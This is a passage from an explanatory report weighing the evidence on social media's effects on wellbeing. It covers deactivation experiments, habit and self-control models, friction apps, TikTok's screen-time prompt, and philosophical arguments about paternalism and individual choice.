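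Following people over time can't settle whether social media harms them. Allcott and colleagues applied the usual survey methods to their own data, both comparing different people and following the same people over time, and checked the estimates against their experiment. The survey estimates were biased in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. This is a problem for both Haidt and Rausch's studies and the Manchester study.

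Expert reports don't settle the question either. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescents and found that they shared less than 1% of their sources. A politician who quotes one report could have found a different conclusion, based on different studies, in another. Andrew Przybylski, an Oxford psychologist long sceptical of claims about digital harm, also co-wrote *From social media to artificial intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025), which urges researchers to correct these weaknesses before they study how AI affects children.

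Haidt and Rausch's strongest reply is that a small average improvement in wellbeing can move many people out of the range that suggests depression. Their example uses a questionnaire with an average score of about 51 and a standard deviation of about 7, on which a score below 41 suggests clinical depression. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, the share below 41 would fall from roughly 7.7% to 5.0%, a reduction of about a third. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the assumed improvement. With the Facebook estimate of 0.060, the share falls only to 6.8%, a reduction of about a tenth. Both calculations assume that people near the threshold benefit as much as everyone else and that effects found in adults apply to teenagers. Haidt and Rausch expect teenagers to benefit more because puberty is a sensitive period for the brain, which is plausible, but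 no experiment has tested it.

Finally, the two sides disagree about how much harm a mistaken restriction would do. Haidt and Rausch ask readers to decide as a civil jury would, on the balance of probabilities. They argue that wrongly restricting social media would do little harm, since children would merely wait until 16, while wrongly permitting it would leave millions with mental illness. Odgers thinks a restriction would do more harm than they allow, because a ban takes away places where teenagers meet friends and sometimes escape adults who are harming them. *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health*, a survey in Bradford, provides some evidence for each side. More than three-quarters of the adolescents used social media to connect with friends, and nearly half reported negative experiences.

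Odgers would rather improve teenagers' lives online and offline than keep them off social media. The World Happiness Report's *International evidence on happiness and social media* (2026) offers some support for addressing more than social media use. Across 47 countries, the difference in life satisfaction between pupils with a strong and a weak sense of belonging at school was six times the difference between light and heavy users of social media. These are also correlations, and a country can work on both school belonging and social media use.

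### What an average can hide

Both sides rely on averages, and an average effect near zero can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a platform lowers the wellbeing of 3% of its teenage users by 1.5 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the middle of the population to the bottom 7%, and makes no difference to the rest. Among 1,000 teenagers, 30 would be harmed, and the average loss would be 30 × 1.5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.045 standard deviations, close to the Instagram estimate. If 300 of the others each gained 0.1 because the platform keeps them in touch with friends, the average loss would drop to 0.015, though the 30 would be just as badly off. Even the 2020 Facebook experiment, with a margin of error of about 0.03, could not have detected an average loss that small.

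The example shows only that such harm is possible, since a tiny loss for everyone would produce the same average. To tell these two possibilities apart, researchers would have to count the teenagers who are doing very badly. If 67 in 1,000 would score more than 1.5 standard deviations below average without the platform, a loss of 0.045 standard deviations for everyone would raise that number to about 73, while severe harm to 3% would raise it to about 80. A simple comparison would need more than 20,000 teenagers in each group to reliably detect the difference between 73 and 80, and the Bradford trial has 4,000 in total.

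The experiments so far offer mixed evidence that a minority of users is especially vulnerable. Results for young women on Instagram and for distressed young people suggest that some groups gain more than others from leaving or cutting back, but in the largest experiment neither heavy use nor low mood at the start predicted a larger gain. Children with high or rising addictive use are obvious candidates for a vulnerable group, though nobody has shown that such use causes their higher risk of suicidal behaviour.

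An experiment on individuals also doesn't capture the effects of everyone using a platform at once. A student who leaves Instagram alone may stop hearing about parties because her friends still arrange them there. If her whole year group left, they would arrange parties some other way. Haidt and Rausch add that when teenagers' social lives move online, even those without accounts see less of their friends. The true harm could therefore be larger than any deactivation experiment suggests. Many students say they would want payment to quit alone but would pay for everyone to quit together. The college study partly captures this effect, because Facebook reached a whole campus at a time. Its estimate is about 40% larger than the 2020 Facebook result, as we would expect if group effects matter, but the users and the product were also different. Group effects can also make quitting together more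 harmful than quitting alone. A gay teenager in a small town may lose more if his whole online community closes than if he takes a month's break from it.

Some of the worst harms have little to do with how long people spend on social media. In sexual extortion, or "sextortion", someone obtains intimate images of a victim and threatens to publish them unless the victim sends money or more images. This can begin with one message, so a trial that halves screen time and then measures average mood would probably not detect it. According to internal documents that Haidt and Rausch quote, Snapchat was receiving about 10,000 reports of sextortion a month in 2022, and its staff thought most cases went unreported. In an internal Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the platform in the past week.

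Haidt and Rausch's national totals are less reliable than these figures. They estimate that 39 million Americans aged 10 to 19 use any social media, and apply the 13% to that number to get 5.7 million victims a week. But 13% of 39 million is 5.1 million, and a rate for Instagram users aged 13 to 15 may not hold for 19-year-olds or for people who only watch YouTube. The weekly rate is still alarming without any extrapolation. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* (2026) notes that whether social media is safe for teenagers is a separate question from whether it has measurably changed a population's mental health, and that the two sides have been addressing different questions. For example, a product can expose many children to sexual approaches and have almost no effect on their average mood.

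### What the evidence justifies

The experiments give adults who suspect that Facebook or Instagram makes them unhappy some reason to try leaving for a month, and the case is stronger for young women on Instagram. The average gain is too small to justify keeping adults off these platforms to improve their mood, especially since the people who would lose most by leaving probably never joined the experiments. But the results do undermine the argument that heavy use proves the platforms are good for people, because paying people to stop made them feel slightly better on average.

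No randomised trial has yet shown how much children would gain from using less social media. Parents who delay a child's first account and governments that set a minimum age are relying on studies of older people, surveys, and reports from teenagers and their families. Acting without proof can be reasonable when the possible harm is serious, but the evidence does not justify promising, for example, that teenage depression will fall by a third. A government that sets a minimum age should measure the results and be ready to reverse the policy.

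The case for protecting children from sexual approaches and blackmail is stronger and doesn't depend on the results of the Bradford trial. Companies can make it harder for adult strangers to find and message children, and this would be worth doing even if time spent on social media turned out to have no effect on depression.

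## Can people limit their own use?

Adults who want to use social media less can cut down if they have a good tool and some help setting it up, and there is early evidence that teenagers can too. But few people find such tools on their own, and platforms that sell users' attention lose income when the tools work.

### Paying people to cut down, and letting them set limits

Economists call something addictive if using it now makes people want it more later (habit formation) and if people also have a self-control problem with it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested social media for both in *Digital Addiction*. In 2020 they recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, which did not mention phone use because that might have attracted mainly people already trying to cut down. The final sample of 1,933 people installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook,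 Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They averaged 153 minutes a day, which the paper counts as social media use, although some of it was ordinary browsing.

If cutting down now makes people want less later, the apps are habit-forming. To test this, the researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150, or about $2.50 for every hour not spent on the apps. During those weeks, this group used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day than the others, a cut of 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps less, by 19 minutes a day in the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day in the three weeks after that.

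To test self-control, the researchers gave 60% of participants, also chosen at random, a feature for setting a daily time limit on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When the day's time ran out, the app closed. Some participants could then give themselves extra time at once, some had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes for it, and some could not get any.

The feature was optional, but 89% of the group set limits tight enough to affect them, and 78% still had such limits in the last weeks of the study. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks. People who always use their phones as planned would have no reason to pay for this.

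Allcott and colleagues calculate that use would have fallen by about 53 minutes instead of 22 if participants had kept to their limits. Most of the difference came from people extending their time. About half of the time saved went to other apps on the same phone. Wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations in the paid group, mostly because people concentrated better. In the group with limits it rose by 0.04, too little to distinguish from chance.

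### How habit turns 24 minutes into 48

The paper is best known for its estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. No one observed that figure directly. It comes from a model, which in its simpler version and measured in minutes a day amounts to two equations:

use = planned use + temptation + λ × habit stock

next habit stock = ρ × (habit stock + use)

Each period lasts three weeks. Planned use is what a person with no habit would choose in advance, and temptation is the extra use they would not have chosen. The habit stock is a running total of past use that fades over time. The number ρ (rho) is the share of this stock that carries over into the next period, and λ (lambda) is how strongly the stock raises current use.

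The effects of the payments determine both ρ and λ. Use fell by 56 minutes in the paid period, which lowered the habit stock by 56ρ in the next period and so reduced use by λ × 56ρ. The measured reduction was 19 minutes, so λρ is 19 ÷ 56, or about 0.34. One period later, use was down by 12 minutes because the 56-minute and 19-minute cuts had both lowered the habit stock. Only a ρ of about 0.3 and a λ of about 1.15 fit all three results.

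The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks. In the model, this reduction is the whole direct effect of temptation, but over the long run temptation also raises use by strengthening the habit. If use is steady, the habit stock settles at ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), or about 0.43, times daily use. Multiplied by λ, this means habit accounts for 0.49 of each minute of use, leaving 0.51 for planned use and temptation together. Removing 24.3 minutes of temptation would eventually lower daily use by 24.3 ÷ 0.51, or about 48 minutes, which is 31% of 153 minutes.

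Participants understood much of this about themselves. They predicted almost exactly how much the payments would reduce their use, and they expected the effect to last. But they hardly cut down in the three weeks before the payments began, although they knew the payments were coming and a weaker habit would have made the money easier to earn. Their early response was 12% of what the model predicts for someone who plans fully for their habits. People without payments or limits also underestimated their future use, but only by about six minutes a day. This weakens the case for policies that rely on telling people about the problem, since most of these adults already knew about it.

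The 31% estimate is less certain than the 16% that the researchers measured directly. If the model were right, the effect of the limits should have grown as the habit weakened, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people's motivation may have faded, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. Without the multiplying effect of habit, self-control problems would explain about 24 minutes a day instead of 48. The true figure may also be higher, because limits that people can extend probably don't remove all temptation, and most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried gave larger estimates.

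The effect also varies widely around that average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief for the Hamilton Project, that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They warn that short videos have become far more popular since 2020 and that the sample included nobody under 18.

### A pause before the app opens

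Friction apps try to interrupt a habit before it starts. The best studied is one sec. When a user tries to open an app such as Instagram, one sec shows a short animation and then asks whether they still want to open it. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) followed 280 new users for six weeks. They backed out at the pause 36% of the time. They also tried to open the apps less often as the weeks passed, and by the end actual openings had fallen by 57%. *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024) summarises that study as finding that the option to back out mattered more than the wait.

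Haliburton and colleagues examined the records of 1,039 existing users of one sec, covering 13 weeks on average. Over time, users tried to open their chosen apps less often but went through with a larger share of those attempts. The researchers read this as a shift to more deliberate use, though some users may simply have learned to tap past one sec's screen. Many switched it off from time to time, and their app use rose until they switched it back on. The researchers recruited through a banner inside one sec, so people who had stopped using it could not take part.

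The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority has since tested the same kind of pause on teenagers (*Disrupting Social Media Habits*, 2025). It had 269 volunteers aged 13 to 17 install a version of one sec that only recorded their use for the first two weeks. The authority then randomly assigned them to three groups for four weeks. One group had to wait six seconds each time they opened a social media app. Another had to choose how long they would stay, using a slider that started at one minute, and do a small task to get more time. Every fifth time the third group opened an app, they had to say why they wanted it and how they felt.

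Daily use averaged 3 hours 19 minutes at the start. Waiting cut it by 36% and planning by 31%. The questions made almost no difference, perhaps because they appeared so rarely. Teenagers who had to wait opened the apps 59% less often but stayed 40% longer each time, which fits the idea that the pause mainly reduced absent-minded checking. Planning cut use by 36% among teenagers with low self-control and by 25% among those with high self-control.

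Every group received some intervention, so the percentages compare teenagers with their own first two weeks. But the group that answered questions went through the same weeks with the same app and barely changed, so neither the season nor being studied is likely to explain the drop. A greater worry is that participants chose which apps to connect, and the researchers could not check whether they had left any out. The researchers also had a stake in the result, since Riedel founded one sec and Grüning is its lead scientist, according to one sec's *research* page. Both worked on the Danish trial, though the authority recruited the participants and handled the analysis.

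The trial also bears on whether teenagers feel better when they use social media less. Their satisfaction with social media, sense of connection to others and wellbeing did not change, which is reassuring about side effects but gives no sign of a quick gain in mood. However, with about 90 teenagers in each group, the trial was far too small to detect a benefit of the size found in adults who left Facebook or Instagram (0.04 to 0.09 standard deviations).

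Reminders that arrive in the middle of a session can also work. Mertens and colleagues, in *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, randomly gave half of 70 iPhone users an app called Wellspent, which fills the screen when a session exceeds a limit the user has set. Over three weeks it reduced social media use by about 29 minutes a day. A follow-up paper, *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes*, reports that problematic smartphone use improved too, but problematic social media use and people's confidence in their ability to manage did not.

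A badly chosen limit can even increase use. *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, from the newsletter technosapiens, describes experiments in which people who set themselves a limit spent longer on an app than people with none. In one five-minute task, only limits of 10 to 40 seconds reduced the time spent. People may treat a generous limit as a budget they are free to use up. The tasks were short and artificial, but they suggest one reason for the better results in *Digital Addiction*, where the surveys encouraged participants to base their limits on how much use they considered ideal.

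### Why so few people use them

Before the *Digital Addiction* study began, 5% of the people surveyed used an app to limit their phone use. When the researchers offered them a way to set limits and showed them how to use it, 89% set one. In their policy brief, Allcott and colleagues say that most major platforms and devices now have such tools but that people rarely use them, partly because the companies bury them in settings menus.

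Other explanations are less damning. The volunteers may have been unusually keen, or commercial tools may be too easy to evade. The lost time may also be worth little to the people who waste it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or 22 cents a day. Someone could sincerely want to scroll less and still not think it worth spending ten minutes on settings. That explanation is much less convincing for the 13% who lose more than 100 minutes a day.

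Tools also lose users when they are too strict. *Before You Scroll Again* (Shahu et al., 2026) cites a systematic review in which apps that lock people out worked better than notifications but often frustrated their users. The paper adds that people tend to abandon tracking tools that don't adapt to changes in their lives. A rigid limit may block a message someone needs to read, and they may then delete the tool. But people can usually override Apple's and Google's built-in limits with a tap. A delay of a few minutes is a possible compromise, because it keeps the app available while giving the temptation time to pass.

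Gentler measures are easier to live with, but their effects tend to be small or brief. In *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025), people received notifications showing how much they had used their phones. Average use fell by 6%, from 41 hours 27 minutes a week to 38 hours 57 minutes, then rose to 42 hours 27 minutes once the notifications stopped. In *Active nudging towards digital well-being*, participants used features built into their iPhones, and the old pattern began to return after a few days. Turning the screen grey or batching notifications has the same weakness, because users can reverse either in seconds.

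Warning labels require even less of the user, and there is little evidence that they work. In Anderson and Wood's experiment, warning language made Instagram users want to cut down but feel less in control, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone used Instagram less. Labels give everyone the same message, and even the notifications that told each person their own total reduced use by only 6%, temporarily. Labels may be more useful to parents who are deciding whether to allow an account.

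Parental controls depend on a parent finding the time to use them. TikTok's Family Pairing lets parents set time limits and see reports of their child's activity, according to Euronews (2026). Few families seem to use such tools. Snapchat's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told a US Senate committee in January 2024 that about 400,000 of the app's roughly 20 million American teenage users, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. The number may have grown since. Some parents prefer to agree on a rule with other families. Under the American pledge "Wait Until 8th", parents promise not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. The promise takes effect only when ten families in the same grade have signed. Allcott and colleagues report that more than 145,000 families have joined.

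### TikTok's one-hour prompt

In March 2023 TikTok introduced a daily limit of 60 minutes for users under 18, who can dismiss it or turn it off. Internal documents about the limit became public in October 2024, when Kentucky's attorney general sued the company and accidentally revealed passages that should have been blacked out. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that in TikTok's own test, the prompt reduced teenagers' average use by 1.4%, from 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

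A weak result doesn't prove that TikTok wanted one, since many well-meant reminders fail. The company's measures of success are more damaging evidence. According to OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024), one of TikTok's measures was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". The complaint says that reducing teenagers' screen time was not one. It also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if use fell by more than 10%, and that an executive approved the feature only if it barely affected the company's core metrics.

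A litigant selected this material from the documents. TikTok says the complaint quotes misleadingly and takes outdated material out of context, and points out that it introduced the limit voluntarily. It has also called the European Commission's preliminary findings, which include the criticism that the limit is too easy to dismiss, "categorically false", according to Lexology Pro's *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* (2026).

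In the Danish trial, a six-second wait cut teenagers' TikTok use by 42%, which shows how much a different design might have achieved. The teenagers had volunteered, so the same wait would probably have less effect on TikTok's users as a whole, but Kentucky alleges that a fall about a quarter as large would have been enough to make TikTok rethink its design. A company that earns money from viewing time has good reason not to build such a feature, even if its staff are concerned about teenagers' sleep.

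### Would better tools be enough?

Much of this evidence supports the case for individual choice. When the tools were good, people used them, kept them for months and would even pay for them. Helpless addicts would be unlikely to do that. About 42% of the participants in *Digital Addiction* did not want to change how much they used their phones, and a voluntary tool does not restrict them. Allcott and colleagues agree that, because people differ this much, tools that let them choose their own level of support may suit the problem better than uniform restrictions. The Danish pause blocked nothing, and the teenagers remained as satisfied with social media as before.

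This is a strong reply for adults who know they have a problem. It is a weaker argument for leaving things as they are, because someone has to offer people good tools, and platforms have little reason to. Independent developers do, but they depend on what phone makers allow. *Digital Addiction* had to exclude iPhone users because Apple's system did not let other companies' apps enforce the study's limits. To help people limit their own use, Allcott and colleagues suggest requiring companies to prompt users to set limits, or to switch on default limits that users can change.

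Allcott and colleagues suspect that many teenagers would show little interest in limits, because they may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them. The Danish results show that a tool can help teenagers with poor self-control once it is on their phones, but not whether they would install it themselves or keep it for longer than four weeks. A school could find out by offering the pause to every pupil, without payment, and counting how many still had it switched on a year later.

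## When is it fair to leave the choice to the user?

Many adults can cut down on social media with a good tool, but few look for one. A defender of individual choice can accept this and still oppose further rules, arguing that how adults spend their free time is their own business. Critics of social media tend to underrate this position, but it depends on conditions that social media only partly meets.

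### The case for individual responsibility

John Stuart Mill made the classic argument for leaving the choice to the individual in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may restrain an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good is not a sufficient reason. He argued that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than an official does, and care more about the result. A regulator who sees that someone spends three hours a day on Instagram can't tell whether they are wasting time or keeping up with sisters on another continent.

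Mill also thought that judgement, like muscle, grows stronger only with use. If so, a government that manages people's screen time leaves them less able to cope with the next absorbing product. Anderson and Wood's experiment slightly supports this, since Instagram users felt less in control after reading that their use might be addictive. The newsletter Roots of Progress makes a similar argument about food. Famine was the main danger for most of history, but once food became plentiful, people had to learn new eating habits. The newsletter argues that people will likewise learn new habits for social media. It accepts that companies should design healthier products, but calls law a blunt instrument because no government can force people to eat well without also preventing much that is harmless.

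Some of the evidence on adults also favours letting them choose. Quitting Facebook or Instagram improved their wellbeing only slightly on average, and many participants in *Digital Addiction* did not want to change how much they used their phones. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs the average user only 22 cents a day. If that is right, a rule that caused every user more than 22 cents' worth of annoyance a day would cost adults more than it could save them, leaving aside effects on other people.

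Few defenders of individual choice would apply their argument to a six-year-old or to a customer whom a company had deceived. They assume that the user is a competent adult, knows what the product does, can act on considered preferences, can leave without losing too much, and personally bears any harm.

Mill stated the competence condition explicitly and excluded children. By his argument in *On Liberty*, a 14-year-old therefore has no right to scroll past midnight, though the book leaves open whether parents or the state should decide. Bhargava and Velasquez note in *Ethics of the Attention Economy* that shops won't sell cigarettes to a ten-year-old and casinos won't admit one, but little prevents the same child from using the internet. If parents decide for the child, the other conditions apply to them. They need to know what the app does and be able to refuse it without cutting their child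 off from friends.

### What users know and what they want

Mill's example of an uninformed choice is a person about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn the person, a bystander may pull them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. But someone who knows the bridge is risky and has a reason to cross should get only a warning.

*Digital Addiction* found that social media users know a good deal about their own habits, but they know much less about the product. Companies run experiments on their users and can keep the results to themselves, as Meta did with its 2020 test of the effects of leaving Facebook. Bhargava and Velasquez also point out that a feed, unlike a cigarette, keeps adapting to its user. As a result, what a user learned about an app last year may no longer be true.

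A well-informed person may still act against their own plans, and economists disagree about how to interpret this. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that people can become addicted knowingly. The smoker in their model weighs today's pleasure against all the later harm, including the stronger craving that today's cigarette will cause, and smokes only if the pleasure outweighs the harm. Making cigarettes harder to get leaves such a person worse off, so only harm to others could justify the restriction.

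Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin changed one assumption. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) and later papers, people give extra weight to whatever happens immediately. In a simple version, a factor β (beta), somewhere between 0 and 1, shrinks everything in the future:

perceived value = value now + β × value later

Suppose that another hour of videos at midnight brings 10 units of enjoyment and 14 units of tiredness the next day, and β is 0.6. At noon both lie in the future, so the user values the hour at 0.6 × (10 − 14) = −2.4 and plans to go to bed on time. At midnight the enjoyment is immediate, so the user values the hour at 10 − 0.6 × 14 = 1.6 and keeps watching. The user has counted only 8.4 of the 14 units of tiredness. The other 5.6 units are the internality, the harm that people do to their future selves and fail to take into account. In Becker and Murphy's model β is 1, so the user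 keeps to the plan made at noon and there is no internality.

The findings in *Digital Addiction* fit O'Donoghue and Rabin's model better than the rational addiction model. Rational addicts would have started to weaken the habit before the study began paying them to cut down, but participants hardly did. Most participants also accepted limits on their own later choices, which a person without present bias (β = 1) has no reason to want. The paper attributed 31% of social media use to self-control problems.

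The plan a user makes at noon may not always be better than what they do that night. Someone might plan to go to bed early every day, stay up talking instead, and be glad of those conversations years later. A limit is easiest to defend when users choose it themselves and keep it after trying it, as most participants in *Digital Addiction* did.

O'Donoghue and Rabin also addressed the complaint that rules burden many people to help a few. In 2003, with Colin Camerer, Samuel Issacharoff and George Loewenstein, they proposed "asymmetric paternalism", which favours measures that greatly help people who make mistakes and burden everyone else very little. It would support a default limit that a user can lift after a short wait, but not closing the accounts of adults who use them happily.

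### The cost of leaving alone

People who stop going to a restaurant they dislike lose nothing if others still eat there, but people who leave a social network can lose out if everyone else stays. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) measured this difference among American college students in the summer of 2023. Their main analysis covers 371 users and 336 non-users of TikTok, 235 users and 25 non-users of Instagram, and, for comparison, 272 users of map apps.

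The researchers asked each student about giving up the platform for four weeks in three situations. In the first, the student would leave while everyone else stayed. In the second, all the other participating students at the university would also be offered money to leave. In the third, one student would decide whether to deactivate every participant's account, including their own.

Students made a series of choices between an account and a sum of money, which narrowed each answer to a $20 range. They had a reason to be honest because a computer would draw the actual offer. Anyone it selected would receive the full offer if it exceeded their stated minimum and nothing otherwise, so exaggerating could only lose them a deal they wanted. For the collective decision, the researchers promised to pay the other users exactly what those users had said they required, so nobody had to worry about making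 classmates worse off.

| Average for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when classmates also get an offer | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would give up for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would choose, unpaid, for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

A student whose answers match the TikTok averages would pay $24 to have it switched off for everyone on campus, herself included, but would need to be paid $55 to quit alone. If her wellbeing is zero when nobody on campus uses TikTok, it is −$24 when everyone does and −$79 (−24 − 55) when she is the only one without it. She therefore stays on TikTok, although she would prefer that nobody used it. On these figures, the whole $55 is the value to her of not being left out, but an economist who asked only about quitting alone would conclude that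 TikTok benefits her by that amount. The same calculation for Instagram puts the average user at −$6 when everyone uses it and −$53 as the only one without it.

The non-users' answers are consistent with this. On average, they would give up $65 for others to leave TikTok and $39 for others to leave Instagram, although the Instagram figure is unreliable because it comes from only 25 people. By contrast, students on average wanted their campus to keep map apps, so dislike of phones or large technology companies is unlikely to explain all of the social media result.

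Among users who said they would prefer a world without the platform, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying. On Instagram, 76% of this group mentioned it. On TikTok, 40% did, and 33% mentioned addiction. When asked to rank the outcomes, a third of TikTok users put quitting on their own first, which fear of missing out can't explain. Some of them probably have trouble stopping as well as a fear of missing out.

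The dollar figures deserve caution. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably like the platforms more. The median Instagram user, unlike the average one, would have wanted to be paid $10 to accept a campus without it. The collective shutdown would have gone ahead only if two-thirds of the students at a university had signed up, and no university reached that share. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of reaching it at 45% on average, and the researchers concede that their wording may have come close to deception. When asked more bluntly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, though 60% wanted it off their campus for a month.

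If students are trapped, the table suggests that they would find it hard to escape by agreeing to leave together. The average TikTok user still wanted $39 to leave even when classmates had an offer to leave too, so each member of a pact would have a reason to return. Families who sign the "Wait Until 8th" pledge have an advantage because a parent can enforce it. Several of the researchers have since founded Nomo, a company that arranges collective breaks from social media, so they now have a commercial interest in showing that such pacts can work.

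Other research suggests that leaving might be easier when friends leave too. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) compared one person leaving TikTok with an American ban that removed everyone. People valued other social apps substantially more under the ban, presumably because their friends would be there too. That makes leaving TikTok easier, but it may only move the trap to Instagram. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025) stress the value of specific connections over the total number of users. A pact among five close friends might therefore help a good deal even if the rest of the campus kept using the app.

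### Is feeling left out a harm to others?

Mill's principle never protected choices that harm other people, and the non-users' answers suggest that each new account makes life slightly worse for those without one. But this harm is the discomfort of being without something, and Mill refused to treat one person's displeasure at how another lives as an injury. Bursztyn and colleagues also surveyed 500 Americans about other products. Of those who owned a luxury brand, 44% would rather live in a world without it, and 91% of iPhone owners wanted Apple to release a new model every other year instead of annually. If the discomfort of being without something justified restricting TikTok, it would seem to justify restricting luxury goods too.

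Missing out is more than displeasure, though, since a student who never hears where the party is can't go to it. Companies also cause some of the exclusion. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of TikTok, which hides comments from people without an account, and X, which hides full threads. These features attract users by making it worse to stay away. A rule against them would take nothing from people who already have accounts and would make it easier for others to stay off the platforms.

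The economics writer Ryan Avent instead argues in *Time to outgrow social media* that using less is a duty to other people, much like cutting carbon emissions, because each person's use makes it harder for others to quit. This individual responsibility is more demanding than managing one's own screen time, and the experiment shows why few people would meet it. A conscientious student who quits bears the $55 loss alone and gives each classmate a benefit too small to notice.

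A tax would spread the burden more evenly. From the students' answers, Bursztyn and colleagues calculate that some tax on social media use would leave the students better off as a group. But it would also shrink the network for people who enjoy it. The researchers doubt that broad limits on adults make sense, since older people may feel less pressure to join and may use the platforms more for information and entertainment.

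### Who benefits from talk of personal responsibility?

George Loewenstein, one of the five economists and lawyers who proposed asymmetric paternalism, has since turned against much of the work that followed. Chater and Loewenstein (2023), in *The i-frame and the s-frame*, distinguish two ways of seeing a social problem. The i-frame locates it in individuals, who need help to choose better, and the s-frame locates it in the rules and institutions around them. Chater and Loewenstein now think behavioural scientists, themselves included, were wrong to concentrate on individuals, because the results were disappointing and the promise of a cheap fix drew support away from laws and taxes that would have done more.

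Their evidence on results comes from two large American "nudge units", which design small changes to how people receive information or choices. The average effect across 126 trials covering 23 million people was 1.4%, compared with 8.7% in studies published in academic journals. They also cite evidence of lost support. In experiments, people who only heard about a green-energy nudge became less favourable to a carbon tax. In Japan, households randomly chosen to report what they did to save energy also became less supportive of such a tax. By the same logic, legislators might lose interest in a rule on autoplay once a platform launches a screen-time dashboard.

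The evidence doesn't show that this is inevitable. When people learned how little the green-energy nudge would achieve, their support for the tax rose. A meta-analysis that Chater and Loewenstein cite found that environmentally friendly behaviour reduces support for policy only slightly. These studies also concern the climate, where one household's effort makes almost no difference, whereas a person who scrolls less gets the extra sleep. Some individual tools for social media, such as the six-second wait in the Danish trial, do much better than the average nudge. But few people install them, and a law requiring platforms to offer them would change the system to help individuals choose.

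The suspicion that companies promote the i-frame for their own benefit is better founded. Chater and Loewenstein argue that corporations have long blamed social problems on individual weakness while lobbying against regulation. Tobacco is the clearest example. For decades, American cigarette makers publicly disputed that smoking was addictive. In court, they told juries that smokers knew the risks and had chosen to take them, but in 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had deceived the public about both disease and addiction.

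Gambling companies urge people to bet responsibly, but they would lose much of their income if everyone did. A House of Lords committee reported in 2020 that 60% of the British industry's profits came from the 5% of customers who were problem gamblers or at risk of becoming so.

Personal responsibility is still a reasonable idea. Millions of smokers have decided to quit and succeeded. Gamstop, Britain's self-exclusion scheme, also starts with a gambler's own decision to ask for exclusion, and since 2020 the regulator has required every licensed online operator to take part. An equivalent for social media would let adults lock themselves out of every large platform for three months with one request. The precedents are also weak evidence of how harmful social media is. Cigarettes kill up to half of the people who keep smoking them, and the deactivation experiments found no harm nearly that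 severe.

Mill made an exception for this kind of business. In *On Liberty*, he argued that the state may restrict sellers of strong drink in ways that would otherwise violate their freedom, because they have a real interest in drunkenness.

### The wrong of addicting users

Bhargava and Velasquez think a company wrongs adults when it gets them hooked, even if it replies that they signed up freely and could have left. They begin with harm, which they measure against the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of what a dignified life requires, including health, emotional development and friendship. They argue that the benefits of social media don't excuse the harm, because a company could connect people without unpredictable rewards or endless scrolling.

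They then argue that the company insults its users as well as harming them. Its feed becomes harder to resist by learning from what they watch, so the company uses their own behaviour against them. They also use this point to answer the complaint that regulation demeans adults. A paternalist who tells people they don't know what is good for them is condescending but at least cares about their good, whereas a company that gets people hooked treats their good as irrelevant.

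Finally, they call the practice exploitation, because the company profits from a craving that its users can't easily escape when work and study keep them online. The business model makes this worse, because a platform that sells advertising earns more only while people keep looking. By contrast, a cigarette maker earns the same if the buyer throws the packet away, as does a streaming service if a subscriber watches nothing all month.

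The argument from harm is the weakest because it requires both a real addiction and proof that the addiction causes the harm. Bhargava and Velasquez rely mainly on correlations and small experiments, and larger experiments since then have found modest average effects. The two also make it sound easy to separate the benefits from the addictive design. Platforms could remove infinite scroll without losing much, but the ranking that keeps compulsive users watching also helps everyone else find videos they want. YouTube's attempt to predict "valued watchtime" also suggests that at least one company gives users' interests some weight.

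The charge of exploitation is easier to defend. The Prindle Institute notes that addiction is only one way to explain how these companies wrong people. A company exploits users if it knows many of them want to stop, profits when they fail, and designs the product to make failure more likely. If Kentucky's complaint is accurate, TikTok came close to this with its one-hour prompt.

### Blame and prevention

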